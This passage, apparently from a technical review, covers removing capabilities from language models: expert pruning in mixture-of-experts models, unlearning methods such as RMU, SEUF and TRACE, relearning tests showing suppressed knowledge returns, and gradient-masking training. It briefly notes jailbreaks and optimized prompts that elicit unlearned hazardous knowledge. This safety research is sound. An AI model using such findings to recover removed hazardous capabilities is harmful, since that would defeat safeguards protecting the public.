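taken over the tokens that the expert processes. It then deletes the experts with the lowest scores. In Qwen3-Coder-480B, deleting half the experts this way lowered the average on programming tests from 63.6% to 61.9%. Deleting the half that the router picks least often lowered it to 1.0%.

This conflicts with part of Engmann and colleagues' explanation for why pruning works. They argue that early layers are so redundant that almost any way of choosing which experts to remove works. That may be true for small removals in the models they tested, but it can't be true for removing half the experts in Qwen3-Coder.

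As with neuron pruning, the text used to score the experts affects which abilities survive. When Lasby and colleagues scored experts on general web text instead of code, the pruned models' programming accuracy collapsed, in some cases to zero.

Engmann and colleagues did not test whether an expert's preference for a subject predicts damage to performance on that subject when the expert is switched off. The Command A+ results suggest that it often does when a group of experts is switched off together. Heavy use across all subjects is a weaker predictor of damage. When Salomone and colleagues masked up to 32 of the experts used most in every subject, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only about 11 points.

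Single experts can have clear effects in some designs. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tests a model whose router organizes tokens by meaning. Switching off one expert in one layer lowered the probability of "brain" as the next word after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. The researchers had selected the expert with the highest router weight for that prompt, so the result shows that a single expert can shape a medical prediction, but not that the model had lost any medical knowledge.

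### Experts that cover for one another

Removing experts one at a time can miss those that can compensate for each other. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a researcher who removed one rock at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

A harder case is a backup that starts working only after the main part fails, as some attention heads in language models do. Testing heads one at a time reveals the main head but not the backup, so the researcher has to remove the main head and then search again. Masking an expert in an MoE model creates a similar problem, because the expert that replaces it may be able to do the same job.

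Engmann and colleagues found a great deal of redundancy in OLMoE. They removed up to seven of a token's eight active experts in a single layer, starting with those that had the highest router weights. In the six layers they tested, the average error rose as follows:

| Layer | One expert removed | Two removed | Seven removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.068 |
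| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.083 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.431 |

In layers 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight active experts hardly mattered. The remaining expert can't plausibly have replaced the other seven, so most of the compensation probably came from other layers. An audit that removes experts from one layer at a time would then find little damage in each layer it tested, even if removing the same experts from several layers at once would do a lot of damage.

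The averages also hide rare but severe failures. In the last layer, the median rise after seven removals was below 0.02 nats, but the rise was at least 2.6 nats at the worst 5% of positions. A hazardous capability might depend on a few such positions, which would barely affect an average over ordinary text.

MoE models may be more redundant than dense ones. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same laboratory, on 906 simple facts and associations, such as the capitals of countries. They removed the parts of each model that contributed most to the correct answers and measured the relative drop in how often the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely next tokens.

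| Parts removed | Drop in OLMoE | Drop in OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Top attention head | 0.06% | 16% |
| Top 10 attention heads | 9% | 50% |
| Top 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35% | 96% |

The ten heads are about 4% of the heads in OLMoE but only 1% of those in OLMo, which makes the difference more striking. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of having experts, because OLMoE also trained on about twice as much text, with more code and mathematics. The extra training alone might have made it more robust.

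Deleting OLMoE's most important neurons left about two thirds of the facts accessible, so the facts are not stored only in those neurons, though the neurons clearly contribute to them.

### Why single effects do not add up

Effects of single removals can be misleading even when they are not zero. Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, give an example with three equally weighted experts whose outputs are 8, 3 and 10. The layer's output is their average, 7. Extending the example to pairs shows what happens when experts leave together:

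| Outputs removed | New average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 |
| 8 and 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 and 10 | 8 | 1 |

Removing experts 8 and 10 together does twice as much damage as the two single removals combined, because when only one is removed, the other compensates for it. Removing experts 3 and 10 together, however, does less damage than removing either alone, because one had been lowering the average and the other raising it.

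Song and Zheng give the general formula for removing a set of experts that the router does not replace. If c is the original output and W is the total weight of the removed experts, the output changes by

Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − c) / (1 − W),

where the sum covers the removed experts, with outputs fᵢ and weights wᵢ. For 8 and 10, this is (1/3 + 3/3) / (1/3) = 4. The terms in the sum can reinforce or cancel one another, and the denominator shrinks as more experts go, so no list of single effects can give the answer.

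*Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) presents HOPE, a pruning method that takes pairs of experts into account. For every pair in a layer, HOPE multiplies the two experts' contributions on the tokens that both process, measuring each contribution as the router weight times the size of the output. The averages of these products form a table F. HOPE estimates the damage from deleting a set of experts by adding up all the entries in F for that set, including each expert's entry with itself.

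Suppose experts A, B and C have entries with themselves of 4, 4 and 5, A and B have an entry of 3 with each other, and both have an entry of 0 with C. A method that ranks experts individually would delete A and B, since they have the lowest scores. The penalty for deleting them is 4 + 4 + 2 × 3 = 14, because the pair counts once in each order. The penalty for deleting A and C is only 4 + 5 = 9.

Without the entries for pairs, HOPE chooses practically the same experts as REAP, so any difference between the two methods comes from the interactions. Tseng and colleagues compared five pruning methods on three models with up to 122 billion parameters. When they removed 40% to 50% of the experts, HOPE's average rank was 1.58, where 1 is best. At these rates, it beat REAP on a difficult software engineering test by 2.8 percentage points on average and by 6.1 at most. The advantage was smaller when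 they removed fewer experts, as one would expect if the damage comes from breaking up groups.

This is good evidence that interactions between experts affect what a model can do after a removal, but HOPE captures only some of these interactions. It considers only pairs within one layer, so it misses larger groups and compensation between layers. It also uses the sizes of outputs and ignores their directions, so it treats every pair as if its members reinforced each other, even when they work against each other, as in the example with 3 and 10.

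Other pruning studies support choosing experts as a group. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy*, estimated that a layer's experts produce at most about 65% as many distinct output patterns as there are experts. Their methods, which look for experts that complement one another, scored better on average than methods that rank experts individually. But Song and Zheng found that making their score more exact, by adjusting it for how the surviving experts' weights change, made pruned versions of one model differ more from the original.

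Since an auditor can't test every combination, Mueller suggests keeping the most damaging removal, looking for the next one, and repeating. He also suggests activating a part on text where it is normally idle, to see whether the behavior appears. He adds that truly redundant causes may be uncommon in language models, since several parts often each add a little to the same effect. In that case, removing one part at a time would reveal each part's contribution, provided the test is sensitive enough.

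### Checks before placing a capability in a module

An auditor who wants to claim that a capability lies in a module should at least do the following:

- Fix the module, the tests and the pass mark before the ablation, and choose the experts on different text from the text used to judge the damage.
- Compare the module with many random sets that have the same number of experts in the same layers and handle a similar share of the subject's tokens. With 100 sets instead of ten, the auditor could report how often a random choice does as much damage.
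- Measure side effects on unrelated subjects as well as on close neighbors, and report their actual size. A ratio of one third can still mean that the model has become much worse at something people need.
- Use at least two collections of text and two kinds of task, including one in which the model has to do the work itself. With 25 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 10 percentage points. With 1,000 problems, it is 1.6.
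- Switch off further experts that favor the subject, in other layers too. If the capability falls much further than other capabilities do, some of it was outside the module.
- Run a relearning test, using related text that does not teach the capability.

The Arabic family in Command A+ comes closest to meeting this standard. Salomone and colleagues defined the family in advance, compared it with random sets of experts, and confirmed the result on a second collection of text and at full precision. But they did not look for Arabic ability in the remaining experts. They also had no useful test of accuracy in Arabic, because reading comprehension scores were too close to the maximum to tell the families apart. Switching the family off made the model much worse at predicting Arabic text, but the model may still understand the language.

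## Pruning and unlearning in models already trained

Developers can try to remove a capability from a trained model by deleting some of its parts or by retraining it until the capability seems gone. Researchers tried both methods on dense models before trying them on the experts in mixture-of-experts models.

### Deleting neurons that favor one subject

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced a method called selective pruning. It gives each neuron the score

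score = importance on forget data / (importance on retain data + ε),

where importance is usually the neuron's average activity, ignoring sign, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The neurons with the highest scores go first. Suppose one neuron averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text, while another averages 2.0 on code and 1.6 on other text. Their scores are about 3 and 1.25, so the method deletes the first neuron, although the second is more active on code. A method that looked only at activity on code would delete the second and do more harm to everything else.

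Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each step, because other parts of a model sometimes take over from the deleted ones. In OPT-6.7B, a dense model from Meta, accuracy at predicting code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%. The neurons differ in what they contribute, but a developer could not remove most of the programming ability this way without noticeably damaging the model's performance on general text.

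Capabilities were harder to separate in Pythia than in OPT, Galactica and RoBERTa. Pythia was also the only one of the four trained without dropout, which silences random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make models more redundant and so harder to separate, but they now suspect the opposite. The comparison doesn't show whether dropout explains the difference, because the models also differ in their training data and, in OPT's case, in the activation function.

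Closely related skills were harder to separate. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages worked less well than removing code while keeping general text. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, found the same pattern in an image classifier. They pruned neurons until the model lost half its accuracy on one group of images, then measured its accuracy on the others. Accuracy on insects and on other invertebrates fell together, as did accuracy on fish, aquatic mammals and reptiles. When they aimed for an 80% loss, the damage was much less specific to the targeted group.

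They also pruned Mistral 7B, a dense language model, until its accuracy on biomedical articles had dropped by 20%. Its scores fell significantly on exams in professional medicine, medical genetics, anatomy and college chemistry. This would be a serious problem for a developer who wants to remove knowledge of pathogens from a model that doctors use.

Pochinkov and colleagues ran the same neuron selection on untrained networks with random weights. The neurons selected for different subjects overlapped in a pattern broadly similar to the trained model's, even though an untrained network has learned nothing. Part of the overlap between "fish neurons" and "reptile neurons" therefore reflects only the similarity of the pictures. The losses in accuracy are better evidence that the trained model uses the same neurons for both.

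### Narrow skills that need broad training

If removing one skill from a broad model is hard, a developer might instead train a narrow model that never learns the unwanted skills. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) introduces an artificial task for testing when this works.

Each input is a string of 0s and 1s, with four control bits followed by 64 task bits. Each control bit stands for a simple skill. When only that bit is on, the network must report whether a particular set of four task bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. When all four control bits are on, the network must do the same for the 16 bits in the four sets combined. This composite skill can build on the simple ones. For example, if the sets contain one, two, three and one 1s, three of the sets have odd counts, and because three is odd, the total is odd too.

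Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the simple and composite skills, and 27 of them learned the composite skill. They trained another 40 on the composite skill alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

This is because a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits in this kind of task still does no better than guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the four simple skills only has to combine their results.

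If real skills depend on one another like this, a developer may have to train a broad model first and remove the unwanted skills afterwards. The dependence would also limit which skills the developer could remove, since deleting a simple skill would disable the useful skills built on it. Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is contrived and note that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

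### Why pruning did not separate the skills

They next trained networks on two composite skills, A and B, each built on three simple skills of its own. A and B used different task bits, so nothing in the task required them to share neurons. To keep A and remove B, the team measured how much deleting each neuron changed the error on A, then removed the neurons with the smallest effect and briefly retrained the network on A.

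Pruning alone quickly damaged A, the skill meant to be kept. Retraining repaired A, but B, the skill meant to be removed, often survived too. Even after the heaviest pruning from which A could recover, some retraining on B restored part of it. Some neurons mattered to both skills.

The result depended on a network's random initial weights. In some networks, pruning for A did eliminate B. Since the task and the pruning method were the same, the difference must come from how each network arranged its skills.

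Michaud and colleagues then tried to rearrange the skills by adding a group lasso penalty during further training. This penalty is the sum of all the neurons' norms, where a neuron's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If a skill needs a total squared weight of 2, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 when the skill is spread evenly over two neurons, but only √2, or about 1.41, when it is all in one. The usual penalty on squared weights would be 2 in both cases, so it doesn't favor gathering the skill into fewer neurons.

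After 10,000 steps of training on A with this penalty, the team could delete more neurons without losing A, and they could not restore B at any level of pruning. This is the cleanest removal in their study, but removing one hazard from a general model is harder. Their network had to keep only A, so the penalty could erase everything else. To remove only virology, a developer would have to retrain on data that covers all the skills worth keeping.

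The penalty helped less in a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, where the aim was to keep the ability to predict Python code. The penalty allowed more neurons to be deleted before the error rose, but it slightly reduced the model's performance. Ordinary pruning followed by retraining on Python seemed more efficient overall.

Choosing the neurons carefully also made no lasting difference. Models that lost the neurons estimated to matter least for Python started out better than randomly pruned models, but the gap closed with retraining. When one carefully pruned model had returned to the original error of about 1.3 nats, its randomly pruned counterpart was at 1.301. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the model does not seem to have separate Python and non-Python neurons, at least none that their method can find.

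This seems to conflict with the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose models could no longer program after losing their top code neurons but performed much better after losing random ones. Retraining probably explains the difference. The choice of neurons determines the immediate damage, and further training can repair it. The Llama experiment measured only Python, so it does not show which other skills the pruned models still had.

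### How RMU scrambles hazardous text

Unlearning leaves all the neurons in place and changes their weights. RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* and has become a standard point of comparison. It works on the model's internal activity at one chosen layer. Let h be that activity for a given token in the original model and h′ the activity in the model under training. RMU minimizes

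L = average over forget data of ‖h′ − cu‖² + α × average over retain data of ‖h′ − h‖².

Here u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far along u the activity should go, and α weights the second term. The first term pushes the activity for every hazardous token toward the same meaningless point, usually a distant one that later layers process poorly. The second term keeps the activity on harmless text where it was.

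In an example with two numbers per token, if cu is (6, 8) and a hazardous token has activity (1, 2), the first term is (6 − 1)² + (8 − 2)² = 61. If a harmless token's activity has moved from (3, 1) to (3, 2), the second term is α × 1. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses α = 1,200, so this small change in the harmless token's activity would count about 20 times as much as the first term.

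RMU updates only three layers: the chosen one and the two before it. The scores, in percent, changed as follows:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Overall MMLU scores changed little, but the losses were larger in the subjects closest to the hazards. Zephyr's scores held steady in college biology and computer science but dropped sharply in virology and computer security. *The WMDP Benchmark* attributes this to the retain data, which came from general Wikipedia articles and so gave RMU little information about which parts of virology to keep.

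The WMDP team prepared harmless biology and computer security texts to use as retain data, but found that RMU worked better without them, because training on closely related text retaught some of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* cites a vocabulary overlap between forget and retain data of 20.8% for biology and 27.5% for cybersecurity.

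### Why unlearning disturbs the router

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models pose an extra problem, because unlearning can change which experts process the hazardous text. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied four unlearning methods to two MoE models and found much more damage to other abilities than in dense models. One method, gradient ascent, trains a model to predict the forget data badly. It lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's WMDP score from 41.9% to 29.5%, but also its MMLU score from 59.8% to 33.9%.

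The team tracked the router's choices during unlearning. At the start, six to nine of the 64 experts in a layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite handled most of the hazardous tokens. As training went on, the router sent more of these tokens to other experts. This rerouting lowers the model's accuracy on hazardous text without changing the experts that originally processed it. The training also damages the experts that now receive the text, and the model needs those experts for other things.

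Freezing the router doesn't prevent this. The router in each layer selects experts based on the previous layer's output, so when training changes an expert in layer 5, the router in layer 6 receives different input and may select different experts. With the router frozen, gradient ascent still cut Qwen's MMLU score to 32.4%.

SEUF (Selected Expert Unlearning Framework) tries to keep the hazardous text and the training in the same place:

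1. It runs a sample of forget data through the model and averages the router's weight for each expert.
2. It picks the single expert with the highest average in the whole model.
3. It trains only that expert and its router, using an existing method such as RMU.
4. During training, it adds a penalty, called an anchor loss, that keeps the router sending tokens to the chosen expert.

The anchor loss is the squared distance between the router's weights and a target that gives the chosen expert 1 and every other expert 0. If four active experts have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first belongs to the chosen expert, the loss is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.50. If the chosen expert's weight falls to 0.1 and the others rise to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 1.10.

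With RMU as the unlearning method, the scores were:

| Version | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.9% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 55.5% |
| RMU alone | 26.1% | 35.6% | 25.3% | 45.4% |
| RMU with SEUF | 25.4% | 53.5% | 28.6% | 54.2% |
| RMU on a random expert | 35.1% | 59.5% | 27.2% | 51.8% |

SEUF avoids most of the damage to MMLU while changing only 0.06% of the parameters. Training more experts lowered MMLU scores further. With gradient ascent on DeepSeek and a WMDP score near 25%, MMLU was 51.0% after training one expert and 25.7% after training the top six across different layers.

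The random-expert control gave different results in the two models. In Qwen, training a random expert left much more hazardous knowledge accessible, so the choice of expert mattered. In DeepSeek, training a random expert lowered the WMDP score slightly further than training the chosen one, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 2.4 more points. If corrupting an arbitrary expert works about as well, the chosen expert can hardly be the main store of the knowledge. More likely, badly corrupting either expert disrupts the signal that later layers need to answer the questions.

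RMU does not always harm MoE models this much. Mixtral-8x7B lost only 1.1 points on MMLU, although Zhuang and colleagues note that this result relied on ad hoc adjustments. Jin and colleagues ran RMU on Qwen3.5 without lowering its MMLU score. Shifts in routing are a risk, but a carefully tuned method can avoid most of the harm.

### Protecting the experts under training

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, identified a further problem with retain data, which protects an expert only if the router sends some of it there. The experts that process hazardous biology most often may process very little of the general Wikipedia text that researchers usually use as retain data.

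They started from gradient difference, a method that trains the model to predict forget data worse and retain data better. The training signal that reaches an expert is

−p_f × g_f + λ × p_r × g_r,

where p_f and p_r are the shares of forget and retain tokens that the expert processes, g_f and g_r are the average signals from those tokens, and λ sets the weight of the retain data. Suppose expert 1 processes 40% of forget tokens and 2% of retain tokens, while expert 2 processes 10% of each. If g_f and g_r are equally strong and λ = 1, the push to forget is 20 times as strong as the protection in expert 1, but the two are balanced in expert 2. Raising λ to 20 would balance them in expert 1 and leave expert 2 with 20 times as much protection as pressure, so no single value suits both.

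The team's method, TRACE, first uses a standard outlier rule to select every expert that processes an unusually large share of the forget data. For example, if the middle half of the experts process between 4% and 10% of forget tokens, the cutoff is 10 + 1.5 × (10 − 4) = 19%. TRACE trains only the experts above the cutoff. It then gives extra weight to the retain tokens routed to those experts, so that each expert gets protection roughly in proportion to the pressure unlearning puts on it.

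| Version | Qwen1.5-MoE: biology / cybersecurity | Qwen1.5-MoE: MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: biology / cybersecurity | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.4% / 42.4% | 59.5% | 58.6% / 39.5% | 56.7% |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% / 26.6% | 23.0% | 32.7% / 29.9% | 37.2% |
| SEUF | 26.7% / 25.5% | 49.2% | 26.0% / 30.5% | 45.5% |
| TRACE without extra weights | 25.1% / 28.1% | 57.3% | 24.2% / 25.7% | 53.4% |
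| Full TRACE | 26.6% / 27.5% | 58.2% | 26.2% / 26.5% | 55.4% |

With gradient difference alone, Qwen scored below chance on MMLU, so its low WMDP scores only show that it could no longer answer questions. Most of the improvement came from choosing which experts to train. The extra weights on retain data added 0.9 points on Qwen and 2.1 on DeepSeek.

The comparison probably makes SEUF look worse than it is. In Zhuang and colleagues' own tests with RMU, SEUF lowered DeepSeek's MMLU score by only 1.2 points, about the same as TRACE's 1.3. TRACE has a clearer advantage on Qwen, whose score fell 1.4 points with TRACE and 6.3 with SEUF.

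Xie and colleagues also ran gradient difference with a retain set of harmless biology and cybersecurity texts, which the router sends to much the same experts as the hazardous texts. With this retain set, gradient difference did about as well as TRACE did with general Wikipedia text. Poor coverage by the retain data therefore explains much of the damage that ordinary unlearning does to these models.

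### Suppressing knowledge and removing it

Good WMDP and MMLU scores do not show that unlearning removed the knowledge from the parameters, as the rebound in Jin and colleagues' relearning test made clear.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal strictly. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning completely removes this fact, the resulting parameters should not differ predictably from those that unlearning would have produced if the organization had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead. In information-theoretic terms, the mutual information between the parameters and the answer should be zero. If the parameters still depend on the true date but the model does not produce it, the knowledge is only suppressed.

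A low test score doesn't prove that knowledge has been removed from a model. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects Zephyr-7B's internal activity while the model runs, without changing any parameters. This lowers the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, slightly below what RMU achieved on the same model, and lowers MMLU by less than one point. All the knowledge is still in the parameters, and anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the redirection. *K-Bench* (2026), which compares unlearning methods in AI agents, also warns that these methods may suppress what a model says while leaving the underlying representation intact.

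RMU does change parameters, but its effect may be similar. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), an RMU model is highly sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous concept appears in the prompt, the model distorts its internal activity for every later token. The layers that RMU does not change may still contain the knowledge, but the distorted input they receive prevents the model from using it.

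The WMDP team looked for hidden knowledge with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's internal activity. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the team took this as evidence that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. Deeb and Roger object that probes can find information in a model's activity but may miss information in its parameters. They note that people have jailbroken RMU models, using prompts that elicit the hazardous knowledge, even though probes on these models fail.

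Further training is a better test. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, trained models on general web text after unlearning. RMU had cut Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP biology from 66.3% to 14.6%, and the training brought it back to 65.7%. Llama-3-8B fell from 71.0% to 10.8%, then rose to 72.0%. LLMU, another unlearning method, failed in the same way. The web text may have included some biology, but a short run of general training could hardly have taught the models so much specialized material from scratch.

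Changing the prompts gave much weaker evidence. Translating questions into other languages or adding unrelated example questions raised accuracy by up to 1,750%, but that was a rise from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing. The starting scores were so low because the models often failed to pick any answer, so some of the gain came from getting them to answer at all.

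Deeb and Roger designed a relearning test that should not reteach the model the facts it is tested on. They had a model unlearn a set of facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event should not help the model recall the year of another, unless the retraining reverses a general tendency to suppress such facts.

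The unlearning methods tested were RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. Recovery was measured as the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had not done much harm to other knowledge. The ratio somewhat overstates what survived, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, a model that had lost everything would still score about 25% by guessing, which gives a ratio of about 31%.

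In a control that supports the design, a model that had never seen a set of invented birthdays was retrained on four fifths of them. Its accuracy on the rest reached at most 31.2%, not far above guessing.

A high score after this retraining shows that the model still had the knowledge, but a low score would not prove that the knowledge had been removed. A method might hide each fact in a different way, so that retraining on some facts would not recover the others. The test also does not work for skills such as programming, because training on some programming problems teaches a model to solve others.

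*The WMDP Benchmark* proposed unlearning mainly for companies that keep their models on their own servers, and suppression can be a useful safeguard there if it withstands clever prompts. Zhuang and colleagues attacked a model treated with SEUF using 400 optimized prompts and recovered almost nothing. But prompts don't change the parameters, and SEUF had left 99.94% of them unchanged, so the knowledge might still return if someone retrained a published copy.

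### Poor methods or inseparable capabilities

These failures may be due to poor methods, so they do not prove that hazardous capabilities are inseparable from useful ones. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their pruning was simple and that a better method might keep some skills while removing others.

There is a lot of evidence that damage to other abilities comes largely from the unlearning method. On the same Qwen model, the MMLU score was 23.0% after gradient difference and 58.2% after TRACE, with similar WMDP scores, so most of the damage from gradient difference was due to the method rather than the model. Methods are also still improving. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU on both biology and cybersecurity, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

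Entanglement persists even with better methods, and how easily a skill can be removed depends on the network as well as on the method and the skill. Wybitul and colleagues found that the same method can do much less damage to a model whose knowledge is better separated. Similarly, one pruning method separated the skills in some of Michaud's toy networks but failed in others.

Overall MMLU scores may also miss the entanglement that matters most, since RMU's losses were concentrated in the subjects closest to the hazards. TRACE could have similar losses despite a high overall score. A stricter test would compare performance on hazardous questions and harmless questions from the same specialty.

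Entanglement poorly explains why knowledge returns after retraining. If it were the main obstacle, unlearning should succeed once developers stop protecting the model's other abilities. Deeb and Roger tested this by weakening the retain term, the part of the training loss that protects those abilities. Retraining still recovered much of the forgotten knowledge, even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained knowledge to 25%. The same often happened when they left out the retain term entirely.

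Some of the same methods worked better on knowledge the model had learned late. Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays in a short extra round of training and then tried to remove them. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, close to what guessing would give. RMU still left most of the birthdays recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that extra training makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they tested only one such dataset. If they are right, how a model acquires knowledge affects how easily a developer can remove it.

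## Training models with removable modules from the start

Developers can also use a model's original training to prepare for removing a capability later. The simplest way is data filtering, which means leaving hazardous text out of the training data. The model then learns little hazardous knowledge, so further training has little to bring back.

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering in 2025 on models with published weights. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), filtering withstood further training better than unlearning did. But sorting the text is difficult. The O'Brien team's classifier caught 98% of the hazardous biology, but 56% of what it flagged was harmless, and the filter removed more than 8% of the training data. A less sensitive classifier would keep more harmless text but also miss more hazardous text.

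Filtering also requires training a separate model for each combination of permitted subjects that users need. Several research teams have therefore tried to get the effect of many filtered models from one training run. They let the model learn from the hazardous text but confine most of that learning to parameters they can delete later.

### Controlling which parameters learn

A network learns by computing a gradient for each parameter, the rate at which the error would grow if that parameter increased. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed multiplying the gradients by a mask that depends on the text. A part of the network learns from a text as usual if its mask is 1 and learns nothing from it if its mask is 0. The mask does not affect predictions, so the whole network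 still helps predict the next token.

Suppose a model predicts a number as a + b, where a belongs to the general part of the network and b to a removable module. The correct answer is 5, and the parameters start at a = 2 and b = 1. The squared error is (a + b − 5)² = 4, and the gradient is 2(a + b − 5) = −4 for both parameters. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary training raises both by 0.4. If a mask multiplies a's gradient by 0, only b rises, to 1.4. With many repetitions, b approaches 3 and a stays at 2. Deleting b then leaves a prediction of 2, the same as deleting it before training on the example.

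Gradient routing works less cleanly in real networks. Cloud and colleagues first tried it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They added neurons to some layers, routed stories about forests and trees to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When every forest story was labeled, models trained on filtered data resisted relearning best, and gradient routing did only about as well as RMU once the team corrected for general damage. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability on forest stories than filtering did. It also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew as the team routed more text.

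They then trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the error by 1.69 nats on a collection of hazardous biology text and by 1.94 nats on general web text, so the damage was not specific to biology. Briefly retraining the model on general text reversed most of the increase. After this repair and a relearning test with two biology documents, the error was 0.18 nats above its original level on biology and 0.03 nats above it on general text. A rise of 0.18 nats means the correct token gets about 17% less probability, a modest loss of knowledge.

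### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues published a stricter version, SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking), in December 2025. The original method blocks gradients at the neurons' activations, which also changes the gradients of earlier layers and lets some of the general part's output weights learn from forget data. SGTM computes all gradients normally and then sets those of the protected parameters to zero.

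It reserves some neurons and attention heads in every layer for the knowledge to be removed, and it treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled forget data | All | Reserved parameters only |
| Labeled retain data | General parameters only | General parameters only |
| Unlabeled text | All | All |

On labeled retain data, SGTM sets the reserved parameters to zero before the model makes its prediction. This trains the general part of the model to work without them, which should prevent the kind of damage that Cloud and colleagues had to repair. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero.

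For the main test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget data were the articles that Wikipedia's own topic classifier labeled as biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for the forget data. They compared SGTM with a weak filter that removed biology articles and a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

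The relearning test consisted of training each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until its error on biology fell to that of a model trained on everything.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The original model was trained on about 137 million tokens of biology. Recovery after SGTM took two thirds as many tokens, and recovery after RMU took less than a tenth as many.

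SGTM's model was slightly worse at general text than the filtered models, and a weaker model might relearn anything more slowly. So Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general ability as SGTM's model. SGTM's model then took about as long to relearn biology as the model trained with the weak filter. Its error on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that SGTM had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

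### What the removal costs

To make the losses easier to compare, Shilov and colleagues worked out how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same error. On biology, the figure was 99% for SGTM and 95% to 96% for the filters, so all three methods left the model about as good at biology as an ordinary model that had barely begun training. The other subjects show what this cost:

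| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The negative figures mean that filtering improved general knowledge, because the filtered models were trained on fewer subjects with the same compute. SGTM made general training 5% or 6% less efficient (Shilov and colleagues give both figures).

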